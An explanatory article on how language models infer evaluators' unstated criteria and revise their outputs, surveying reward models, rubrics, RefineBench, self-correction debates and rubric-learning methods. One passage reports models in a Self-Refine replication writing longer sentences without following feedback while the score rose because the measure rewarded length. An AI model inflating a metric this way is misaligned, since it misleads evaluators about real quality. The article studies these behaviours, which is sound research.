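# Counterfactual reasoning about evaluators: how language models predict judgements they have not received and revise their output

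## Evaluators, criteria and judgements that were never given

In counterfactual reasoning about evaluators, a language model predicts judgements it has not received and uses the predictions to revise its output. Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive; ChatGPT and Claude are built on them. Someone or something usually judges what they write. A user complains about the length of a summary, a safety filter blocks a reply, and during training another model may score every answer. The *evaluator* is whoever or whatever judges the output, which can be a person, a scoring model, or a language model with instructions for judging.

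Evaluators tend to care about more than they mention. A doctor who asks a model to summarise a patient's notes may complain only that the summary leaves out a drug allergy. The doctor would object just as much if the next version included the allergy but also invented a diagnosis or ran to three pages. A model that could predict those objections would be more likely to add the allergy without causing them.

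### How evaluators score text

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on turning raw language models into assistants, writes $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the output. Here $x$ is the doctor's request together with the notes, and $y$ is the summary. An evaluator applies criteria $c_1$ to $c_m$. Each *criterion* is one respect in which it judges the output, and $s_j(x, y)$ is the score on criterion $c_j$. *AgenticSum* (2026), which describes a system for summarising clinical notes, uses four criteria, so $m = 4$. A small language model reads the note and the summary and gives a whole-number score from 1 to 5 for hallucination (invented content), factual consistency, completeness and coherence.

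A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, with or without weights and score levels. A checklist is a rubric of yes-or-no items. Lambert reprints a ten-item rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Five items are hard rules, such as giving exactly five artefacts and taking each from a different culture and period. The other five are looser principles, such as leaving out unnecessary detail. Some rubrics also give their items weights. A prompt for writing science rubrics, also in Lambert's book, specifies weights from 1 to 5 for desirable items and −1 or −2 for common mistakes.

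Scores do more than grade finished work, because developers also use them to train the model. In reinforcement learning a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes so as to earn more. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. It begins by switching the heater on and off at random and ends by heating the room when it is cold. For a language model the action is usually the whole output, and the reward often comes from a *reward model*, a separate network that developers train on human comparisons. People see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one, and training fits the reward model $r$ to their choices through the formula

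$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

If two outputs have equal rewards, people should be equally likely to prefer either one. They should prefer an output whose reward is one point higher about 73% of the time. The language model then writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring outputs more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

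A reward model of this kind returns one number for the whole output. A low reward may come from an invented fact or from excessive length, and the number alone does not show which. Language models used as judges can provide more information. Lambert reprints the instructions from MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, which tell the judge to compare two answers, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then explain briefly and name a winner or a tie. These criteria are written in the judge's prompt, which the models answering the question do not see.

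An *unstated criterion* is one that the evaluator applies but has not told the model. Researchers can withhold criteria deliberately. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) tests how well models revise long research reports. It scores a draft on every criterion in a rubric, picks a few of the unmet ones at random, and has a language model write user feedback about those few. In one experiment in *Judging in Latent Space* (2026), an evaluation model uses a rubric both to write feedback and to score the revision, while the revising model receives the question, the response and at most some form of the feedback. In such setups, a revision may damage something the feedback didn't mention. *Seq@K* (2026), a study of models working through repeated rounds of feedback, counts a criterion as broken when the old version passed it, the new version fails it, and no request in the feedback referred to it.

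### The missing judgements

Suppose the evaluator has read $y$ and scored it on criterion $c_j$. The model has not received the score the same evaluator would give a different output $y'$ on that criterion, $s_j(x, y')$. An example is the doctor's judgement of a summary that adds the allergy in a footnote. The model also lacks the evaluator's score for the existing output on another criterion $c_k$, $s_k(x, y)$. For instance, the doctor commented on completeness but was not asked about length. Each of these missing scores is a *counterfactual judgement*, which is the judgement an evaluator would have given on an output it was not shown or on a criterion it was not asked to apply.

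A model can have one kind of ignorance without the other. It might predict very well how complete the doctor would find any summary, without knowing that length matters to them. A revision raises both kinds at once, because the rewritten text is new and the evaluator will apply every criterion to it, including those it has not yet commented on.

A model can also work in reverse, from a desired score to a text. In *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a language model receives a reading passage, a rubric, a student's summary and a set of desired scores, such as a 4 for language where the student earned a 2. It has to write a summary that would earn those scores while staying as close as possible to the student's. This is very similar to revision, where the writer needs a small change to the text that changes the judgement.

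### Chance, self-evaluation and simulatability

In the study of causation, "counterfactual" has a stricter meaning. It involves changing one thing about an actual occasion and holding everything else fixed, including the outcomes of chance. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model asked for its favourite colour. Language models produce text in small units called tokens and normally pick each one at random according to a set of probabilities. In the example, the model answered that its favourite colour was blue, the colour of the sea. If one replaces "blue" with "purple" and the model continues with new random draws, which is an intervention, it may thank the user for asking and return the question. The strict counterfactual keeps the original random draws, and in the example it yields purple, the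 colour of lavender. Chatzi and colleagues obtain it by storing the state of the random number generator at every step and reusing it.

An evaluator's score also depends partly on chance. Let $u$ stand for everything that varied by chance on the day, such as a judge model's random sampling or a human marker's tiredness, and write the score as $s_j(x, y, u)$. The strict counterfactual score for a revision $y'$ is then $s_j(x, y', u)$, with the original $u$. Suppose a judge model that can only pass or fail an output had a 60% chance of passing $y$, and did pass it. The revision raises that chance to 70%. If the judge is run again with new random sampling, it will fail the revision 30% of the time. Under the sampling scheme that Chatzi and colleagues use, the revision is certain to pass if the noise is held fixed, because the change made a pass more likely relative to a fail.

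That certainty is of little use in deciding how to revise. A model needs a prediction of how the evaluator is likely to judge $y'$ next time, given as an average or a spread over the possible values of $u$. *Evaluator simulation*, a model's prediction of the score or comment a particular evaluator would give, is a forecast of this looser kind. Anyone can test it by showing $y'$ to the evaluator and comparing the result with the prediction. The stricter counterfactual can't be tested this way with a human marker, because nobody can restore the marker's mood at the time of the original judgement.

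In self-evaluation, the model gives its own assessment of the output instead of predicting someone else's. The annotation form in *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) has a heading about whether a comment is toxic, but it then includes a question about what percentage of non-binary people would rate the comment as toxic or very toxic. Someone who saw nothing wrong with the comment could still answer 60% without contradiction. Similarly, a language model may rate its own summary as excellent and correctly predict that a particular doctor will dislike it.

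In the similar-sounding *counterfactual simulatability*, an observer tries to predict the model, rather than the model predicting an evaluator. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model will also say "yes" about penguins. If it says "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, such inferences matched the actual answers only about 80% of the time on yes-or-no tasks. A good score on that test shows that the model's explanations make its answers predictable, but doesn't measure how well the model predicts the judgements of a doctor or a judge model.

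### Faithfulness, conciseness and toxicity

Three criteria are useful examples because people use them widely and score each in several ways. One is *faithfulness*, which a summary has if its source supports everything in it. On the strict reading, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, so the summary's score is the minimum of its sentence scores. If two supported sentences score 1 each and an unsupported one scores 0, the minimum is 0, while the average is 0.67.

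Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, asked which of these two rules human annotators follow in practice. They had five language models judge every sentence in four collections of summaries for which people had given only an overall verdict, then compared the human verdicts with the minimum and the average of the sentence judgements. The average tracked the human verdicts better for all five judges on two collections, and for three of the five on the other two. A minimum is more sensitive to a judge's mistakes than an average is, which alone could have produced this pattern, so Zhang and colleagues checked the judges against sentence labels made by hand and found their error rates low enough for the comparison to hold. They also reviewed 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries people had accepted as faithful, and found that 61 were unsupported. A model that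 applied the definition strictly would therefore predict too many rejections from these annotators.

*ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) gives an equally strict definition of conciseness, under which an answer is concise if no word can be removed without harming its meaning or accuracy. Its measure has a language model shorten the answer in three ways (a paraphrased summary, a selection of its sentences, and a version without non-essential words) and averages the compression. More often, evaluators rate conciseness directly, people on a five-point scale and language models on a scale such as 0 to 10. In the paper's small test, on answers drawn from 50 Wikipedia pages, a language model's direct ratings did not correlate significantly with those of three human raters, while the compression measure reached a rank correlation of up to 0.63.

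Judgements also depend on what the evaluator sees. The human raters in that test saw the question alongside the answer, whereas the judge prompt in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), used to score conciseness from 0 to 5, includes only the response. Without the question, a paragraph of background that it called for can look like padding. Subject matter has a similar effect. Ghafari and colleagues give the example of regulatory disclosures in finance, which may look redundant but are still required.

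Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, was the standard tool for measuring *toxicity* for a decade. It returns a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) shows that the instructions for the people who labelled its training data required a comment to meet only one half of that definition. As with faithfulness, the definition became looser when people applied it. The score does not measure a fixed quantity of harm, and researchers chose their own cut-offs, such as 0.7, for classing a text as toxic.

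Perspective also changed without notice. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on a well-known set of prompts, in which a later version of the service moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way. Anyone who had learned to predict the old version would have been wrong about the new one on those prompts. Jigsaw is closing the service on 31 December 2026. The alternatives include language models that receive the definition in their instructions and can use context that Perspective did not use. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), for instance, a language model rates comments from 0 to 100 with and without the comment each one replies to.

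### Models that criticise their own output

The first well-known methods in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output date from 2022 and 2023. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. They then told the model to point out what was harmful in its reply and rewrite it, up to four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The rewritten replies became training data. Next, a language model chose between pairs of replies according to the principles, and the researchers used its choices, together with human choices about helpfulness, to train the reward model for reinforcement learning. When they scored the rewrites with models of human preference, harmlessness rose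 with each revision and helpfulness fell.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) requires no training. One model writes a draft, comments on it and revises it using the comments, for up to four rounds. The prompts steer it towards comments that identify a specific phrase and how to fix it. Results improved by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, but hardly at all in mathematics, where in 94% of cases ChatGPT commented that everything looked good. On tasks with several criteria, such as inventing acronyms, a revision could improve on one criterion but get worse on another, so the method has the model score each criterion separately before choosing a version.

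In both methods the model critiques its own output using principles or examples that the researchers wrote into its prompt. When an outside evaluator's criteria are unstated, the model also has to infer them from the available evidence, predict how the evaluator would judge possible rewrites, and choose one, even when improving on one criterion means doing worse on another. Developers can train this ability directly by checking the model's predictions against the judgements the evaluator later gives.

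## How much revision depends on knowing the criteria

One way to measure how much an evaluator's criteria help a model revise is to give it the criteria and see how much better its revisions become. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *RefineBench* as part of a test of 34 language models. Requests for revision are common. About 10% of the 159,134 ChatGPT queries they examined asked for one. Some users specify what they want changed, while others only ask for something better.

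### The RefineBench test

The test has 1,000 problems from 11 domains. About a third are in mathematics, and the rest include statistics, physics, law and humanities essays. They come from sources such as the California bar exam, South Korean universities and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Each problem has its own checklist, with 9.9 items on average. In one bar exam question, a landowner breaks a contract to sell a lakeside plot and plans to cut down its hundred-year-old oaks. The checklist items for that question include discussing a court order to protect the trees and explaining how to calculate damages if the buyer loses the land.

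Each model writes a first draft and can revise it up to four times. GPT-4.1 evaluates each response by answering yes or no to each item, and its answers agreed with those of human experts 90% of the time. A response passes only if it meets every item. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first drafts met 72.5% of their items on average, but only 29.5% of the drafts passed.

Lee and colleagues varied what the model received between turns. In self-revision, it received only an instruction to keep improving the response, or to stop if nothing was left to improve. In guided revision, it received the checklist items it had failed, reworded as instructions, so that "Does the response" became "The response should". In an intermediate condition, which they ran on two models, it received the whole checklist but not the evaluator's verdicts. The table gives the percentage of problems passed.

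| Model and stage | Self-revision | Checklist shown | Guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first draft | 29.5 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, after one revision | 30.7 | 70.7 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, after four revisions | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, first draft | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after one revision | 4.8 | 45.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after four revisions | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |

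Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points when it revised without help. Its final score was 44.5 points higher with the checklist than without it, and the verdicts added another 18.9. After four rounds of guided revision it still failed only about 5% of problems, so its poor self-revision came mainly from difficulty finding what to fix. Llama 3.1 70B had more trouble fixing known faults, since it still failed 30% of problems under full guidance.

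Telling the model which criteria it had failed made little difference at first. After one revision, Llama 3.1 70B did slightly better with only the checklist than with a list of its failures. Guided revision did better in later rounds, when the feedback listed what the latest version still lacked, while the model with only the checklist mostly stopped improving.

None of the 34 models gained more than 2.6 points from self-revision, and many got slightly worse. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 20.8% on its own and reached 98.4% with guidance. GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1% on its own and reached 79.0% with guidance. Very small models did poorly with or without guidance, and Llama 3.1 8B reached only 30.1% with it.

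Lee and colleagues also gave models half of the checklist items as feedback and withheld the rest. The models addressed the items they received but mostly continued to miss the others. Because the same model was revising the same response in both cases, this is strong evidence that the difficulty lies in working out what to change rather than in making the changes.

More reasoning did not solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher when it could reason for longer, but its gain from one turn to the next stayed small. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, used about 70% fewer reasoning tokens after its first turn. In an example that Lee and colleagues reprint, it tried several approaches at first, but by the third turn it mostly confirmed that its existing answer was consistent. The share of checklist items it met fell from 44.8% to 34.5% over the five turns.

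Law was a partial exception. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points there through self-revision and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. Legal exam answers tend to cover a conventional set of doctrines, which may make a missing one easier to think of.

### Real criteria and leaked answers

The checklist contained the evaluator's actual criteria, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 75.8% is best read as an upper limit on what it could achieve by imagining them. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small models, argues that a model that fails with perfect information will also fail without it. A model that succeeds with perfect information may still fail without it, because an imagined checklist would leave out some real items and include others that the evaluator doesn't care about. The model might then make changes that gain nothing or damage something the evaluator values.

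Some checklist items also gave away parts of the solution. Although a few institutions supplied their own marking criteria, most problems came only with a reference answer. Language models turned the main points of that answer into checklist items, which the researchers then edited. Experts with doctorates judged 96% of a sample of 854 items appropriate for marking, but an appropriate item can still reveal part of the solution.

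The examples in the paper's appendix vary a lot in how much of the solution their checklists contain. One biology problem lists eight groups of species and traits and asks which three are correctly matched. An item in its checklist contains the answer, "1, 4, and 8". A programming problem asks how long the fastest possible interpreter for a toy language would take to run. Its checklist includes the main tricks for solving it, which are to read only the middle character of each statement and to use the faster of two methods to recognise it. By contrast, a chess problem gives the moves of a game and asks who played white, and its checklist does not include the answer, Magnus Carlsen.

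The bar exam checklist falls between these extremes. It mentions irreparable harm and the balance of hardship between the parties, which a well-prepared student would expect an examiner to look for. A model could plausibly predict those items before seeing them, whereas it would have to solve the biology problem to predict "1, 4, and 8". The 44.5-point advantage therefore comes partly from knowing what the evaluator wants and partly from knowing some of the answers. Lee and colleagues did not report separate results for problems whose checklists reveal answers, so we don't know how much each contributes. Guided revision has the same problem, because its feedback consists of the same items.

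It is also unclear how much of the benefit required revision, because Lee and colleagues could have put the checklist in the original request but showed it only after the first draft. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had already found that this can matter. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original prompt did not clearly require it to use all of them. The later feedback prompt included a question about missing concepts, and coverage rose from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues asked for all the concepts at the start, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% in its first draft. Applying Self-Refine to those drafts reduced coverage to 75.1%.

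### An accounting of expected gain

The benefit of a revision depends on how many faults the model finds and mends, and on how much it breaks along the way. Suppose a draft fails $U$ of the evaluator's criteria and meets the other $M$. Let $p$ be the chance that the model imagines any given unmet criterion. Let $q$ be the chance that, having imagined it, the model sees that the draft falls short and mends it. Let $b$ be the chance that the rewrite breaks any given criterion the draft already met. If these chances are the same for every criterion, and the model mends only what it has imagined, the expected change in the number of criteria met is

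$$\text{expected gain} = U p q - M b.$$

In an example with invented numbers, an evaluator has ten criteria and a draft meets seven of them. The model has a 40% chance of thinking of each unmet criterion, a 90% chance of fixing one it has thought of, and a 5% chance of breaking each criterion already met. It can expect to fix $3 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 = 1.08$ criteria and break $7 \times 0.05 = 0.35$, for a net gain of 0.73. Showing the model the criteria raises the 40% chance to 100% and the net gain to 2.35. If the draft had met nine criteria at the start, the model could expect to fix 0.36 and break 0.45 without seeing the criteria, so revising would make the draft worse on average.

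The same numbers show how RefineBench's strict pass rule enlarges the gap between conditions. To pass, the model has to fix all three faults and keep meeting the other seven criteria. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of passing is $0.36^3 \times 0.95^7$, or about 3%, when it imagines the criteria, and $0.9^3 \times 0.95^7$, or about 51%, when it has the checklist. The expected number of criteria met differs much less, at 7.73 and 9.35 out of ten. A model could therefore improve noticeably through self-revision and still hardly ever pass. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, broke about as many items as it fixed during self-revision, and the share it met fell slightly, from 72.5% to 71.4%.

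Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, uses a version of this accounting for questions with a single criterion, whether the answer is correct. If $A$ is the share of first answers that are correct, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1 - A) \times \text{recovery rate} - A \times \text{harm rate}.$$

Zhang measured two rates in models with publicly available weights as they revised their answers without outside feedback. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, so it reflects both finding a mistake and fixing it. The harm rate is the share of right answers that revision makes wrong.

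Two of the results show how much the effect of revision depends on initial accuracy. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B began with 230 correct answers and 1,089 wrong ones. Revision corrected 381 of the wrong answers and made 44 of the right ones wrong, so accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points. On 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B began with 2,921 correct answers and 349 wrong ones. Revision corrected the same share of wrong answers, 35.0%, and made a much smaller share of right answers wrong, 5.4% compared with 19.1%. But far more answers were right at the start, so the 159 newly wrong answers outnumbered the 122 corrected ones, and accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points.

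The wording of the revision prompt also affects the balance between corrections and new errors. Zhang compared five revision prompts on the reading questions and found that all of them reduced accuracy on average, with a neutral prompt reducing it least. Prompts that pushed harder for a different answer produced more new errors than corrections. Any method that tells a model to imagine objections carries this risk, because a model prompted to find a fault may change something that was fine.

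### The dispute over self-correction

Researchers argued for several years about whether language models can improve their own work at all. Self-Refine's gains came mostly in tasks where quality is a matter of preference, not in mathematics. GPT-4's score for rewriting text to reverse its sentiment, for example, rose from 3.8 to 36.2 in the original figures, which *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reprints.

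Huang and colleagues asked why a model that could correct its answer would not give the correct one at first. On a sample of 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4 got 95.5% right initially, 91.5% after reviewing its work once and 89.0% after a second review. Some earlier studies had reported improvements on such problems, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%.

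In the accounting above, stopping at a correct answer sets the harm to zero, because the model changes only wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions, learning that an answer is wrong also rules out an option. GPT-3.5's accuracy on one multiple-choice test rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when revision stopped at correct answers, but fell to 41.8% after two rounds of revision without this rule.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately. They asked five models to identify the first wrong step in step-by-step solutions to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. GPT-4 did best, at 52.9%, although human annotators agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. When the researchers told a model where the mistake was and had it try again, performance improved on all five tasks. Two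 years later, RefineBench found a similar gap between finding and correcting problems, using much stronger models and checklists instead of single mistakes.

Self-revision is appealing partly because people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-[In]Correct*, tested whether the same is true of language models. A model wrote several answers to each question and then chose the one it thought best. The researchers compared the average score of its choices with that of answers picked at random from the same sets. If the model can judge its own work, its choices should score higher.

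The models' choices were usually no better than random picks, or only slightly better. Across 14 models and four kinds of task (mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions), the model's choice had a statistically significant advantage in only two comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo's choices in mathematics were right 94.3% of the time, against 93.6% for random picks. The chat version of Llama 2 70B did worse by choosing, at 36.6% against 42.5%. Stronger models tended to do slightly better by choosing than by picking at random.

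These results don't establish that models can't judge their own work. A small difference may exist even where the tests found no significant one. The candidate answers also came from the same model and prompt, so they were sometimes similar in quality. When the researchers replaced wrong trivia answers with answers to unrelated questions, the models chose far better than chance. Their weakness is in telling a good answer from a plausible bad one, which a reviser usually has to do.

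Jiang, Zhang and colleagues also repeated several of the Self-Refine experiments. When the models compared versions, they preferred their own revisions only 46.5% to 58.7% of the time, depending on the task. In the task that required certain words, the models often wrote longer sentences from one round to the next without following the feedback. The score still rose because the measure rewarded the extra length.

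Another objection is that revising takes several calls to the model. Huang and colleagues found that, with nine responses per problem, taking the most common answer got 88.2% of mathematics problems right, while having copies of the model debate each other got 83.0%. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found that, for small models given an equal number of tokens, repeated sampling beat two well-known methods of self-revision. One method revised only when the model judged its answer wrong. The smallest model never revised on either of two tests, which made the method look good because it used little computation. When the researchers forced the model to revise, its score fell below that of a single attempt.

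The dispute was mostly about problems with one obvious criterion, the correct answer. The models could not reliably tell whether their answers met it. RefineBench adds the problem of working out all the evaluator's criteria. Repeated sampling is less useful there because an essay has no most common answer to pick, and choosing the best of several drafts still requires some idea of the criteria.

### Results on 2026 models

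The strongest models of 2026 can fix almost any fault that an evaluator describes exactly. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as an exact word count or a set of required words. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol eventually satisfied all the rules in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. The weakest model, Qwen3 1.7B, did so in 17.4%.

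Model size and first-draft quality did not fully explain the differences between models. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8%, ahead of several much larger models. When revising other models' drafts on the word-count task, it succeeded far more often than the models that had written them. Qwen3 30B-A3B, by contrast, typically left the word count unchanged, whether the feedback asked for up to ten fewer words or up to twenty more.

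Correcting errors is harder in messier settings. *CCTU* (2026) tests models that use software tools under many constraints and receive detailed feedback when they violate one. Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly better than the others at correcting itself, but models still often failed to correct certain kinds of violation. Thinking for longer helped some models and made others worse, apparently because those models persisted with a mistaken approach.

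Newer models also improve their work by revising it when the goal is clear. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1 all made their code more efficient over ten rounds, with most of the improvement in the first three or four. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that repeated revision on reasoning problems kept correcting wrong answers while spoiling relatively few right ones. In *ThinkTwice* (2026), training a model on solving and revising together improved both. The broad claim that models can't correct their own reasoning is therefore out of date, although Zhang's results show that many openly available models still lose accuracy on some tasks.

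None of these studies repeats the RefineBench experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. RefineBench withheld a long checklist from the models of 2025 and compared their self-revision with guided revision. The newer studies show that the best models have become better at fixing problems in their work, but not whether they have become better at identifying criteria that an evaluator hasn't stated. If they haven't, the gap between self-revision and guided revision is now wider.

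Evidence from literary translation suggests that the difficulty remains. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a study of nine models and seven language pairs in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. Improvements in how fully the translation conveyed the original were smaller and less consistent. The revising models tended to move drafts towards their own style instead of correcting errors.

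## Working out criteria the evaluator has not stated

A model that doesn't know an evaluator's criteria usually has some evidence about them. The task suggests what a good answer needs. The model may also have seen which answers the evaluator preferred, read its comments on earlier work, or learned whether earlier attempts passed. It can use any of this evidence to write down a guess at the rubric. Guessed rubrics can rank finished answers fairly well, but rewriting a strong answer to satisfy one has so far done little to improve its score under the real rubric.

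### From the task alone

A model that has only the request can build a checklist by listing the request's requirements, sketching a good answer, and thinking of ways an answer might fail. For the doctor's summary, it might write "includes every drug allergy in the notes" and "adds no diagnosis that isn't in the notes". It might also write "is clear" and "is complete", which are criteria that almost any competent summary would meet.

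*RubricBench* (2026) measures how good such checklists are. It contains 1,147 pairs of responses with a known human preference, and its makers favoured pairs in which the worse response looks better on superficial features such as length and formatting. For each request, experts wrote a checklist without seeing either response. A judge model applies a checklist to both responses and picks a winner, so random guessing would match the human preference half the time.

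Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used it in *Support Vector Rubrics* to compare rubrics from different sources. When GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, was the judge, its accuracy was 55.2% with no rubric, 59.0% with a rubric it wrote from the request, and 83.1% with the experts' rubric. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, did not close the gap, scoring 61.1% without a rubric and 60.3% with its own. Across five judge models, writing a rubric first raised accuracy for two and lowered it for three.

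The experts also worked from the request alone, so the request and general knowledge were enough for a person to find criteria worth another 24 points that the models missed. Sun and colleagues think the models missed them because they looked for what makes a response good, which produces qualities such as clarity and completeness that good and bad answers often share. The experts named things that only one of the two answers was likely to get right, such as a necessary safety warning. On three broader tests of preferences, where GPT-OSS-120B already judged well, using its own rubrics reduced its average accuracy from 87.0% to 78.5%.

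More thorough procedures improve the guess somewhat. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, had GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics for each request and keep the one whose items best separated a strong model's answers from a weak model's. To find gaps, GPT-5.1 then split the request into separate requirements and checked that the rubric covered each. It also wrote deliberately poor answers that might pass the rubric and had a reviewer model identify their faults. Next, it wrote an answer that satisfied every item and had the reviewer look for anything missing. Finally, the procedure removed items that weak answers passed more often than strong ones, and items that an evasive answer could satisfy.

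Tkachenko and colleagues compared the resulting rankings of new answers with rankings from expert rubrics on four benchmarks. The average rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, was 0.359 for a first draft, 0.408 after one round of additions and removals, and 0.428 after two. Splitting the request into requirements did not change the average. The largest single improvement, from 0.362 to 0.388, came from writing poor answers and listing their faults. Among the RubricBench pairs to which the finished rubrics gave clearly different scores, the preferred response scored higher in only 59.8%. Besides the request, the procedure used sample answers and, for some benchmarks, material that experts had written.

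### From comparisons

Given pairs of answers and the evaluator's preference in each pair, a model can look for criteria that explain the choices. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a language model a request with better and worse responses, and the model writes a rubric of hard rules and looser principles. The model then judges the same responses using its rubric, and the researchers keep the rubric only if the judgement matches the known preference. They use the remaining rubrics to train one model to write a rubric from the request alone and another to judge with it.

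Liu and colleagues trained one model to write rubrics and another to judge with them. The pair averaged 70.1% on a set of preference benchmarks, compared with 57.7% for an untrained Qwen3 8B that did both tasks. Because the judge was trained too, the 12-point gain does not come from better criteria alone. One request asked for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. The trained pair checked the length limit first and chose the shorter answer, while two other judge models chose the longer one, which broke the limit.

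Matching a known preference is also a weak check on a rubric. With a single pair, a useless rubric passes half the time by luck. A rubric can give the right result for the wrong reason. If the preferred answer was both shorter and more accurate, "be brief" explains the choice as well as "be accurate" does. Tkachenko and colleagues tested the OpenRubrics writer against expert rubrics and found a rank correlation between 0.07 and 0.28, depending on the benchmark. But the comparison was uneven, because the OpenRubrics writer is a much smaller model than GPT-5.1 and saw only the request.

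Support Vector Rubrics draws on many pairs at once. Sun and colleagues took 36,591 requests from HelpSteer3, a public collection of preferences, each with a chosen and a rejected response. For each pair they had GPT-OSS-120B propose criteria that would tell the two responses apart. After merging duplicates they had a bank of about 1,000 criteria. The preference for response $a$ over response $b$ is then

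$$F(x, a, b) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i(x, a, b).$$

Here $z_i$ is positive if criterion $i$ favours $a$ and negative if it favours $b$. The weight $w_i$ is the criterion's general importance. A small network estimates $\alpha_i(x)$, the criterion's relevance to the request $x$. Relevance is zero for most criteria, so a rule about computer code does not affect the judgement of a letter.

Training adjusts the weights and the network until $F$ clearly favours the chosen response in as many pairs as possible. For pairs that the rubric still ranks wrongly or barely ranks correctly, a language model then writes new answers that are plausible but worse than the chosen one, and proposes criteria that would distinguish them. The name refers to support vector machines, classifiers whose dividing line depends only on the cases closest to it. After three rounds, the method can take a new request,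 select six criteria from the bank, and apply them to answers it has not seen.

GPT-OSS-120B reached 82.8% accuracy on RubricBench with these criteria, 0.3 points below its score with the experts' rubrics. Four other judge models scored between 77.4% and 82.4% with the same criteria, so the criteria also worked for models that had not proposed them. Asking what makes a good response, instead of what distinguishes two responses, lowered accuracy to 73.5%.

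The result shows that, at least on this test, general criteria learned from past preferences can replace rubrics that experts write for each request. It doesn't show that a model can find the same criteria by thinking harder about the request, because the method needed tens of thousands of recorded preferences. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long runs of words with the test, but HelpSteer3 is also one of the collections from which RubricBench drew its pairs, so some of the gain could come from learning the habits of the same annotators.

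Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, put the problem in terms of probability. They treat the rubric as a hidden variable, something that nobody observes but that would explain the preferences people do observe. Let $q$ be the request, $a^+$ the preferred answer, $a^-$ the other answer and $r$ a rubric. A fixed judge model gives an answer a score $J(q, r, a)$ between 0 and 1 using the rubric. The probability of the observed preference is then

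$$P(a^+ \succ a^- \mid q, r) = \sigma\big(J(q, r, a^+) - J(q, r, a^-)\big).$$

This is the formula for training a reward model, with the judge's score under a rubric in place of the reward. If the judge gives the preferred answer 0.8 and the other 0.3 under one rubric, the probability of the observed preference is about 62%. Under a vaguer rubric, both answers might score 0.6, which makes the probability 50%, so that rubric does not explain the preference.

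The rubric writer, $\rho_\phi$, is a language model that sees only the request. Its training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim \rho_\phi(r \mid q)}\big[\log P(a^+ \succ a^- \mid q, r)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\phi(r \mid q)\,\|\,\rho_{\text{ref}}(r \mid q)\big).$$

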